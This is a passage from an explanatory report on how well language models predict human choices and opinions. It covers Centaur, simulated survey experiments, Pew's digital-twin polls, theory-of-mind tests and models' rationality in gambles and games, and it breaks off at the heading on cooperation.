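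One explanation is that reasoning leads a model towards the correct answer, whereas people often get it wrong. In a sample transcript from Psych-201, a participant who had to decide whether each word on a screen exists in English rejected "seaplane". A model that thinks carefully about whether "seaplane" is a word will become more confident that it is, which is not the answer the participant gave.

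*OmniSimulator* offers another explanation. It found generic justifications and shallow guesses in the models' reasoning, and no real attempt to reconstruct what the user was thinking or feeling. On this account, reasoning about people could still help if developers trained models to do it differently, much as they trained them to reason about mathematics.

These tests mostly involve quick choices and survey answers, which people didn't reason about much. A model's reasoning might be more useful for predicting a negotiator or a finance minister, who does reason through decisions. The tests also leave out the strongest models of late 2026. But they do undermine the assumption that models that reason better will automatically predict people better.

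### Training a model on human behaviour

If post-training pulls models away from human behaviour, developers could instead train them towards it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur* by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million human choices from 160 experiments. The version published in *Nature*, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), also reports that fine-tuning brought the model's internal representations closer to human brain activity.

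Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to the summary in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique more favourable to the dataset than to the conclusions. Psychologists build such models by hand, usually for one kind of task, so it is impressive that a single system matched or beat nearly all of them.

Critics soon found that Centaur behaved in ways no person would. In a digit-span test, participants repeat back a list of digits, and most people manage only a handful. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh summarize the objection that Centaur could recall lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, and that it recalled a list either completely or not at all. The slides add that the instructions had told the model to have perfect memory, which makes the test weaker evidence against it. Science (2025) reported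 that critics also objected to Centaur's superhuman reaction times.

A more basic difficulty is that predicting someone's next choice is easier than simulating the person. When Centaur predicts a choice, it is given everything the real participant did up to that point, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next one. In a simulation it has only its own earlier choices to go on, so its mistakes can build up. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested both abilities and concluded that Centaur predicts well on tasks from its training but doesn't simulate behaviour faithfully. The paper also used a card-sorting test, new to Centaur, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. A simple model built for that test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the sorting itself, it kept following old rules far more than people do.

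Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on its way to being a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) points out that 160 seemingly different tasks are all the same task for Centaur, which is to continue a story about someone in an experiment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system can match people's outputs without working the way people do.

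These are good reasons not to use Centaur as a theory of psychology, but they matter less for prediction, which needs only statistical regularities. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* itself accepts that models like Centaur may become steadily more accurate at predicting some patterns of behaviour.

Fine-tuned models have had mixed results on tasks they weren't trained on. Binz and colleagues later tested Centaur on the Psych-201 experiments that were not in its training data, and it predicted people better than before fine-tuning, by 0.28 on average. That gain is about twice the loss from ordinary post-training, though the lead authors were testing their own model. On SimBench, which is further from its training, Centaur scored 8.5, which was better than the base version of Llama 3.1 70B but about half the ordinary assistant version's 16.6. Centaur kept the base model's ability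 to represent disagreement but lacked the assistant's advantage on questions with one dominant answer.

Later attempts have had the same difficulty with new tasks. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), which learns from how the same person behaves across several tasks, improves on Centaur, but its gains are smaller on types of task missing from its fine-tuning. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that fine-tuning on real survey answers from many countries clearly outperformed other methods, but even the best models struggled, especially with questions they hadn't seen before. If a council wanted to know how its residents would react to closing a school, its question would usually be new to the model.

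## Do systems predict what real people say and do?

Language models are quite good at predicting which of two messages will change more people's minds. They are much worse at predicting how many people already hold an opinion, and worse still at predicting one particular person's answers. A council considering a school closure might want all three kinds of prediction to help it choose which letter to send, estimate how many parents oppose the closure, and anticipate what a particular parent will say at a public meeting.

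### Seventy survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show different groups of people different material and then ask everyone the same questions. The difference between the groups' average answers is the *treatment effect*. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) collects 70 of these experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All used nationally representative samples, and the original researchers had registered their plans in advance.

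GPT-4 then simulated the participants' answers. According to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* in the German newspaper taz, the model received each study's design and answer scales, and profiles of invented people, giving their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared the simulated answers across the groups, as they would have compared real ones.

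The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects. At that correlation, the predictions account for about 72% of the variation in the real effects (0.85² ≈ 0.72). The model was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts.

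Many of the studies had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation stayed high for those studies, and recall of their results can't explain that. GPT-4 may still do best on familiar kinds of effect, since a new experiment often tests an old idea in new words.

GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, writes that its predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, according to the German newspaper taz. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones still gave better predictions than either alone, which suggests that people and the model make partly different mistakes.

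Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions on 15 *megastudies*, large studies that each compare many treatments, with 606 effects in all. Some were field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey. The correlations were lower here but about as high as those for pooled expert forecasts, so these effects are probably harder for anyone to predict.

Other tests give similarly mixed results. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which a language model predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with about 78% accuracy. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports the same overall figure for GPT-4 on a set of 319, with worse results for studies of gender and for non-Western settings. *The AI interviewer* also cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the *interactions*, where the effect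 of one thing depends on another. For example, a letter might reassure parents only if it comes from the head teacher, which a council would need to know before sending it.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these scores may understate what current systems can do. GPT-3.5, its immediate predecessor, did far worse on at least one task. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, collected forecasts of the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, those of 119 experts at 0.87, and GPT-3.5's at 0.07. Prominent open-weight models also did well in Ashokkumar and colleagues' tests. It isn't clear how much better a frontier model of 2026 would do. Correlations for survey experiments are already high, so most of the room for improvement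 is in predicting the sizes of effects and the results of field experiments.

### The right direction and the wrong decision

Suppose a council would prefer to merge the village school with its neighbour, but only if more than half of the parents accept the merger. Currently, 42% do. The finance office asks an AI system how two measures would change that share, and the system predicts effects twice as large as the real ones. The numbers are invented.

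| Measure | Predicted effect | Real effect | Predicted acceptance | Real acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from the head teacher | +4 points | +2 points | 46% | 44% |
| Free school bus | +10 points | +5 points | 52% | 47% |

The system correctly predicts that both measures help and that the bus helps more, and its predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects. But the council signs a £60,000 bus contract because it expects a majority, and it still has to pay for the bus when it doesn't get one. If the office had halved the prediction, it would have expected 47% and kept the money.

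Researchers who use a model in place of a pilot study can make a similar mistake. If the model forecasts a rise from 42% to 52%, they would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the real rise is only to 47%, they would need about 1,550, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the sample required, so a study planned around the model's forecast would probably miss the real effect.

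Exaggeration matters less to someone who only needs a ranking. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write such messages could still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set.

### Pew's digital twins

A system can predict an effect correctly while getting both groups' opinions wrong, because subtracting one group's average from the other's removes any error common to both. If acceptance is really 42% without the bus and 47% with it, a system that predicts 30% and 35% gets the 5-point effect right, although both predictions are 12 points too low.

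A system can also predict the levels closely but get the direction of the effect wrong. If it predicts 45% and 44%, it is within three points of both levels but wrongly predicts that the bus discourages parents. The title of a 2026 paper makes this objection to simulated experiments: *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments*.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, also found an average error of twelve points when it tested predicted levels of opinion. For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (30 September 2026), researchers built a digital twin for each of several thousand members of Pew's survey panel, then gave the twins three recent surveys.

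According to Pew Research Center's account of the method, each twin's profile included the person's age, income, county, religious attendance and voting record, plus 71 answers from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. GPT-5.1, acting as a social-science expert, added observations about what the profile implied. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the survey as that person, one question at a time, with access to its earlier answers. The three surveys involved 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 panel members.

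Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the human results by 12 percentage points on average. The average difference was more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. By comparison, a simple random sample of 3,400 people has a margin of error of less than 2 points.

| Group | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 16.1 |
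| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 13.6 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
| White adults | 12.5 |
| High school education or less | 13.6 |
| College graduates | 11.9 |

The error for all adults is smaller than the error for either party because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. For example, when the twins predicted what share of people thought the United States was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in Iran, their figure was 29 points too high for Republicans and 9 points too low for Democrats, but only 10 points too high overall. A national forecast can therefore look fairly accurate even when the forecasts for each party are badly wrong. Some of the error for small groups may also be sampling noise in the human survey.

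The figure for Republicans is surprising because, according to Bickley, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples in the *Nature* study. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both results may be correct. A model can exaggerate how many Republicans hold an opinion and still predict how a message will shift their opinions.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

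The twins often exaggerated the differences between groups. The examples below come from Pew Research Center's breakdown of the results by group and its *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026).

| Opinion or intention | Real people | Digital twins | Real gap | Twins' gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to follow the World Cup | Hispanic 42%, non-Hispanic 25% | Hispanic 97%, non-Hispanic 22% | 17 | 75 |
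| Billionaires are bad for the country | Democrats 45%, Republicans 14% | Democrats 86%, Republicans 9% | 31 | 77 |
| US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in Iran | Republicans 65%, Democrats 19% | Republicans 94%, Democrats 10% | 46 | 84 |

This is probably partly because post-training narrows the range of answers, which can turn a majority into near-unanimity. In reality, 58% of Republicans have a favourable view of Israel, compared with 95% of their twins.

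Choosing the most likely answer for each twin does not explain the World Cup result, because that would have produced almost no football fans. Most Hispanic adults were not likely to follow the tournament, and their most common answer, at 28%, was "not at all likely". The model seems instead to have relied on a stereotype, despite all the other information it had about each person.

The twins didn't exaggerate every difference. Among real people, 67% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats thought it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces, a gap of 56 points. The twins' figures were 35% and 1%, a gap of only 34 points. Correcting the poll by shrinking every gap would have made this result less accurate.

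In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47% of the questions had at least one option that no twin chose, which never happened in the human surveys. The twins were close on the share of adults who want abortion to be legal in all or most cases (62%, against a real 60%), but fewer than 1% of them wanted it illegal in all cases, compared with 11% of Americans. A council that relied on such a poll might judge the majority view correctly but overlook the people most likely to sue it.

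The errors also varied by model. On a subset of questions, GPT-5.1 described the public's opinions as more extreme than they are, while Opus 4.6 described them as more moderate. The two models' errors therefore don't come from a shared picture of Americans.

Pew's results may understate what current models can do. The researchers ran Opus 4.6 at a low reasoning setting, and they had it simulate individuals to see where it failed. They acknowledge that asking a model directly for a group's percentages is generally more accurate, which fits what Liu and colleagues found with the World Values Survey.

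### Old questions and new events

Events can make a social model out of date. In January 2026, 37% of American adults approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, and by April 34% did. Approval among Pew Research Center's twins was 46% both times, close to the 47% recorded among real respondents in February 2025. The twins' result was about right for Democrats, and nearly all of the error came from Republicans, whose approval had fallen to 69% while their twins' approval stayed at 88%.

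The twins also did badly on subjects that had only recently become prominent. The conflict with Iran began in February 2026, and the twins overstated support for the American strikes by 12 points. A quarter of adults said they had heard a lot about data centres, but only 3% of twins gave that answer.

Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that their system tended to do well on familiar questions and badly on new ones. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They wrote the report for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people.

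Pew's larger test gives less support to this conclusion. More than 120 of its questions had appeared in earlier Pew surveys, and the average error on those was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed. Having asked a question before doesn't seem to help. Trump's approval is unusual because pollsters publish it constantly, and even then Pew's twins gave an old figure. Recent published data on the exact question may help, but then the system is partly reporting other people's polls.

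### Twins of particular people

TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026) describes how GPT-4 anticipated the pattern of a whole group's answers to a personality questionnaire. Predicting each person's answers is a different test, because an average can be right even when most of the individual predictions behind it are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out.

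In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran that test on 1,784 Americans who had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 all of a person's answers and asked it to respond as that person in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The real people took part in the same studies, which gave 164 outcomes to compare.

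Accuracy here means one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one-sixth of the range and the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did the same.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
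|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers made the model almost no more accurate than 14 facts such as age, religion and party did, but they improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. With only demographic facts, the model might predict 3 for both. With full profiles, it might predict 3 and 5, which are still one point off but correctly show which person feels less in control. A model can therefore put people's answers in the right order while getting the values wrong, as it can with treatment effects.

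The ordering wasn't very good either. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variance between people. Even with the best linear adjustment, the typical error of such predictions would be only 2% smaller than that of guessing the average for everyone. The twins did better as a group. Their average answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, which Peng and colleagues estimate is about as informative as asking ten real people.

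The errors also followed patterns. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. Their answers also showed more trust in people and technology than their originals' answers did. The Scimex press release, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes the stereotyping as a twin answering like an average woman instead of a particular one.

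One result suggests that some earlier successes depended on familiar material. People tend to stay with whichever option is already selected for them. The twins showed this *default effect* strongly in a well-known version of the experiment but didn't show it in a new one. Ashokkumar and colleagues' check for memorised results covers particular studies, so it can't rule out this broader familiarity.

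Peng and colleagues also tested newer models (GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro), but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off still gave the best overall results, with a correlation of 0.23. This counts against the view that general capability brings better social understanding, at least for individuals. However, the models' information about each person came from a questionnaire, which may have lacked what was needed for accurate predictions, much as the Fragile Families survey couldn't capture what was happening between Hennessey and her mother.

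### Better data, fine-tuning and a few real people

Defenders of simulation say these are early methods. Jacy Anthis, who co-wrote *Position*, says in Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* that another year of work could bring substantial improvements.

The best-known evidence for AI twins comes from a Stanford project that built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. IBM's *Meet your AI twin* reports that these twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, with 85% accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain that the 85% is the twins' match rate divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when they take a survey twice. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a twin that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%. The ratio fairly allows for people's inconsistency, but it doesn't show how much the interview contributed,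 because a model given no information about the person will also match many answers.

The Stanford team also reported correlations of 0.80 on personality tests and 0.66 in economic games. Those are far above 0.2, but Peng and colleagues say that the Stanford researchers calculated correlation across questions for each person, while they calculated it across people for each question. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that they love their children than that they enjoy queueing, so a model that gave all 1,000 people the same two answers could get that order right for nearly all of them without being able to tell them apart. Interviews may still be better than questionnaires, but comparing these figures can't establish that.

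DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory whose members include Peng, reports that richer descriptions of simulated people can also skew their answers in a more progressive direction. Morris and colleagues found that neither more data nor bigger models helped in their four experiments.

The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the real distribution of answers than the original model's. Training on some of a study's own conditions helped more, improving predictions for its remaining conditions by 71%.

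That improvement was in predicting how a group's answers divide. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on their participants' earlier answers did not improve its predictions of individuals. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had trained on psychology experiments, did worse than GPT.

Some errors can be corrected without a better model. If a system exaggerates effects about twofold, a user can halve its estimates, provided that the exaggeration is similar in the new case. The user can check this by asking some real people. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments*, call simulated respondents an unreliable replacement for human ones and study methods that combine the two.

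In a simple version, the council would survey 200 real parents and simulate both those 200 and thousands of others. The real answers show how far the simulation is off on average, and the council subtracts that error from the simulated result. The simulation then can't bias the result much, but it only helps if it can tell parents apart. With a very large simulated sample and the best weighting, the combined estimate is as precise as a survey of this many real people:

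equivalent number of people = real people surveyed ÷ (1 − correlation²)

With the twins' correlation of 0.2, 200 real parents plus thousands of simulated ones give the council about as much information as 208 real parents would. If better data or training raised the correlation to 0.6, the same combination would give about as much information as 312 real parents.

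## Do systems reason about minds and choices as people really have them?

Some recent language models keep track of who knows what about as well as people do, at least in small artificial worlds. They are less accurate at predicting how people choose. When researchers asked leading 2024 models to reason about which gambles people would take, the models predicted choices that were far more rational than the ones people had made, and the strongest models overestimated people's rationality the most.

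### Maxi and the chocolate

A *false-belief test* checks whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who is wrong about the world. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* retells a story that the psychologists Wimmer and Perner used with children in 1983:

1. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard, so Maxi believes it is there.
2. Maxi goes to the playground.
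3. His mother eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. Maxi doesn't see this, so his belief stays the same.
4. Maxi comes home and wants the chocolate. Where will he look?

The right answer is the blue cupboard, but a child who answers from their own knowledge says the green one. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

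In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed tests of this kind, though nobody had trained them to. The textbook lists a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues among those in which leading models did as well as people on a range of tests.

Maxi's story and its answer are all over the internet, so a model could complete the story without representing what Maxi believes. If the cupboards have transparent doors, Maxi will see the chocolate and go to the green cupboard, but a model that has only learned the original story will still answer blue. Small changes like this sharply lowered the scores of early models. One such failure doesn't prove much, since a hurried human reader might miss the doors too. But a model that fails whenever the story changes probably isn't following Maxi's beliefs.

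A model can also correctly state what someone believes and then fail to use that to predict what they will do. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, a model might correctly say that she doesn't know the milk is sour, and then predict that she will complain about it instead of paying. Gu and colleagues built a test for this gap, called SimpleToM, in 2024. The error in SimpleToM is in predicting someone else's behaviour, whereas the model that Riemer and colleagues tested with rock-paper-scissors predicted its opponent's moves well but chose its own badly.

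Newer models still do much worse when the questions are unfamiliar. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) wrote 800 multiple-choice questions involving changes that characters don't see and beliefs about other people's beliefs. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models from 2025, scored 87 to 88% on an easier public test but below 61% on these questions. Human experts scored just under 90%.

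### Jason's fruit and Jason's films

A system could pass many theory of mind tests using a collection of separate tricks. A theory of mind is supposed to be one set of principles about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. It should apply in new settings and also allow beliefs to be inferred from actions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested for these properties directly in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*.

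They began with *coherence*, which means combining beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way. A character called Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. Since walking takes effort, he should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but a fruit he dislikes. Across all 243 combinations of beliefs, likes and contents, GPT-4o's predictions fitted this rule better than simpler rules that ignored beliefs, desires or costs. The predictions also fitted it better than a rule of always choosing the box, which would be right 85% of the time.

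*Abstractness* means applying the same principles when the details change. Muchovej and colleagues tested this by moving Jason to a foreign film festival, where one two-hour film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, so he can't see both. Each film is action, romance or both, and every situation with the fruit has an exact counterpart with the films. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48. When it had to infer Jason's beliefs and desires from his action, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

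*Consistency* means that the model's explanation of an action would lead it to predict that action. Suppose Jason walks to the basket, and the model's explanation is that he likes both fruits and expected apples in the box. Someone with those beliefs and tastes would open the box, so the explanation fails. When Muchovej and colleagues fed GPT-4o's own inferences back to it, it didn't reliably predict the actions those inferences were supposed to explain, in either setting.

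The abstractness result can be read less harshly, because walking 50 steps and waiting an extra 85 minutes are different burdens, and someone with a good theory of mind might accept one more readily than the other. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rules and with itself, not with people, so it isn't clear how high a person's correlation would be. The inconsistency is harder to explain this way, since it appeared within a single setting. The researchers tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, though they expect other models to behave similarly.

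### Planting a belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested newer models with a reversed false-belief test. The model has to move objects and send people in and out of rooms to make a character believe something, rather than say what the character believes. To make Maxi wrong about where the chocolate is, for example, it could put the chocolate in the blue cupboard while he watches, send him out, and then move it. Harder tasks combine up to three goals or involve beliefs about beliefs.

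Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people split the same tasks among them. The models also answered questions about stories in which the same beliefs had already formed. The percentages below come from Slater and colleagues' counts for the 440 tasks involving a false belief.

| Model | Answered every question about the story | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
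| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | Under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

People did better than every model except GPT-5, although their lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood most of the stories but could produce the beliefs in only a third of cases. GPT-5 had no such gap, and even completed 74 tasks despite having got a question about the matching story wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at tasks in which they act.

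However, GPT-5's pass rate varied more than people's between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points compared with about 1. That might mean GPT-5 still relies partly on associations with particular words. The people had passed two easy tasks to enter the study, and they worked with a drag-and-drop display instead of text.

The characters in these tasks also go wherever the model sends them. They have no reasons of their own and never question the purpose of the move. A real councillor won't leave a meeting because an AI system tells her to, and she may well ask why it told her to leave.

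### Choosing the same word

A *Schelling point* is a choice that people can settle on without talking, because each expects the others to find it obvious. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test whether models keep their own knowledge separate from a partner's. Two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon. Each sees the words *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*, and they win if they pick the same one.

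| Who knows what | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It suits both of them |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know the partner's job | Scalpel | The surgeon can only go by their own job, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either job |

The players also know how much their partner knows. Across ten such scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them fairly small, did so in only about 20 to 30% of games when one player lacked information. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word in about 6% of games. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the instructions told it to think about what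 its partner knew. A common mistake was to choose the word for one's own job, as though the partner could see that job too.

The size of Gemini's lead is doubtful. Gemini 3.1 Pro itself generated the scenarios, so the word associations were its own, and it played only against copies of itself. *Bicycle* is also not clearly the right answer. A surgeon who sees *fabric* and *stitches* on the list could guess that the partner is a tailor and choose *stitches*. People might have done the same, but Rocca and colleagues didn't test any. Still, the smaller models' failures when one player lacks information seem real, because the instructions in that condition make clear who knows what.

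### Predicting which gamble people take

People don't always choose what would serve them best, so knowing what they believe and want isn't enough to predict what they'll do. Suppose someone can have $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble has the higher *expected value* (0.5 × $100 = $50), but many people would take the $40. A system that assumed people maximize expected value would predict that everyone would take the gamble.

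Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, had models predict people's choices in 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people. The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
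| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated with the higher expected value at only 0.48. GPT-4o therefore predicted much more rational choices than people made. Its predictions were still more accurate than the textbook rule, which would have scored 0.48 against people's choices, so its rare departures from the rule must mostly have been in the right direction. But Llama 3 70B, which predicted less rational choices than GPT-4o, was about as accurate.

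Without step-by-step reasoning, the models expected people to be less rational, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. Reasoning improved the correlation between predictions and people's actual choices for all four models that Liu and colleagues tested both ways, but it increased the average squared error for three of them. One would expect this if reasoning makes a model too certain. If 60% of people take a gamble, a prediction that everyone will take it correctly identifies the more popular choice but is 40 percentage points too high.

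When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to the ones people had actually made.

The researchers suspect that models overestimate people's rationality partly because writers and editors remove mistakes from training text before publication. Another cause may be that people overestimate each other's rationality too. In a second experiment, the models saw which set of objects someone had picked and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices. A system like this might be very good at predicting what villagers will think a councillor wants, but much worse at predicting what she will do.

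This makes the mistake hard to correct through human ratings, because a rater who expects people to be rational will find an overly rational imitation convincing. Records of real choices correct it better. Binz and Schulz, who later worked on Centaur, had already fine-tuned a language model on the same gambles, and it predicted people's choices about as well as machine-learning models built for the purpose. The models of 2024 were therefore wrong about something they could have learned. This fits better with a capable system keeping a mistaken picture of people than with people being unpredictable.

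### Two-thirds of the average

A guessing game shows the difference between playing rationally and expecting others to do so. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Researchers describe the players by how many steps ahead they think.

| Level of reasoning | Expected average of the others | Number named |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No expectation, so any number | 50 on average |
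| 1 | 50 | 33 |
| 2 | 33 | 22 |
| 3 | 22 | 15 |

If the steps continue forever, the number falls to 0. This is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, the outcome in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice.

Suppose many people play and their average is 36. The target is two-thirds of that, or 24, so someone who named 22 is only 2 away. A player who named 0, expecting everyone to reason perfectly, is 24 away and loses to anyone who named a number from 1 to 47. That player reasoned correctly from a false belief about the others. A rational player who knew how people really play would have named 24.

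With two players, a player can name 0 without any belief about the opponent, because the lower number always wins. If the players name 10 and 40, the average is 25 and the target, two-thirds of that, is about 17, which is closer to 10. A model's choice of 0 against one opponent is therefore no evidence of how it reasons about other people.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 comparisons, drawing largely on abstracts. Its main source on how models play this game is Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), who found that the models chose numbers closer to the equilibrium than people did in the original experiments. The models may have expected rational opponents, or they may have reproduced a solution found in many textbooks, the explanation Teo favours for well-known games. Asking the models to forecast the average as well would help to separate the two explanations.

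In games where players choose a number, people choose differently depending on their opponent. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. In the paper's own experiment, people also chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, and strong strategic reasoners were especially likely to do so. A system that has learned only from games between people would miss this adjustment, since people treat the system as a different kind of opponent.

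### Do newer models play more like people?

Whether models reason as people do seems to depend on the task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, such as how much risk to accept, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. In tasks about beliefs, such as judging how likely something is, the advanced large models often gave the rational answer. Prompting the models to decide rationally reduced the biases, though someone who wants to simulate people would presumably want to keep them.

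Models also differ widely in their attitudes to risk. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found GPT and Gemini more averse to risk than people, while Claude and DeepSeek strongly sought it. All the models tested gave too much weight to likely events and too little to unlikely ones, more so than people did. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), by contrast, found that most models' attitudes to risk and probability were similar to people's. It also found that a simple psychological formula described the choices of reasoning models considerably better than those of leading conversational models. Given these mixed results, it would be unwise to assume that a new model has human attitudes to risk because an older one did.

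Playing against an opponent with a habit is a better test of whether a model can learn how somebody else chooses. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models and a group of people play the same version of rock-paper-scissors against two computer opponents. The first opponent repeated its move after a win, and after a loss it switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. On average, people won about 2 more rounds than they lost against it, and the models won 4.5 more. The second opponent repeated its move after a loss, and after a win it switched to the move that loses to the one it had just played. People won 6.4 more rounds than they lost against this opponent, but the models lost 6.4 more than they won.

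Both opponents followed fixed rules, so a player who knew the rules could have exploited either. The models may have done well against the first opponent because their usual play happened to suit it. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. Against the second opponent, DeepSeek-R1 lost 20 more rounds than it won, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the extra reasoning training, lost about 6 more than it won. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking roughly broke even.

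### Cooperating and coordinating

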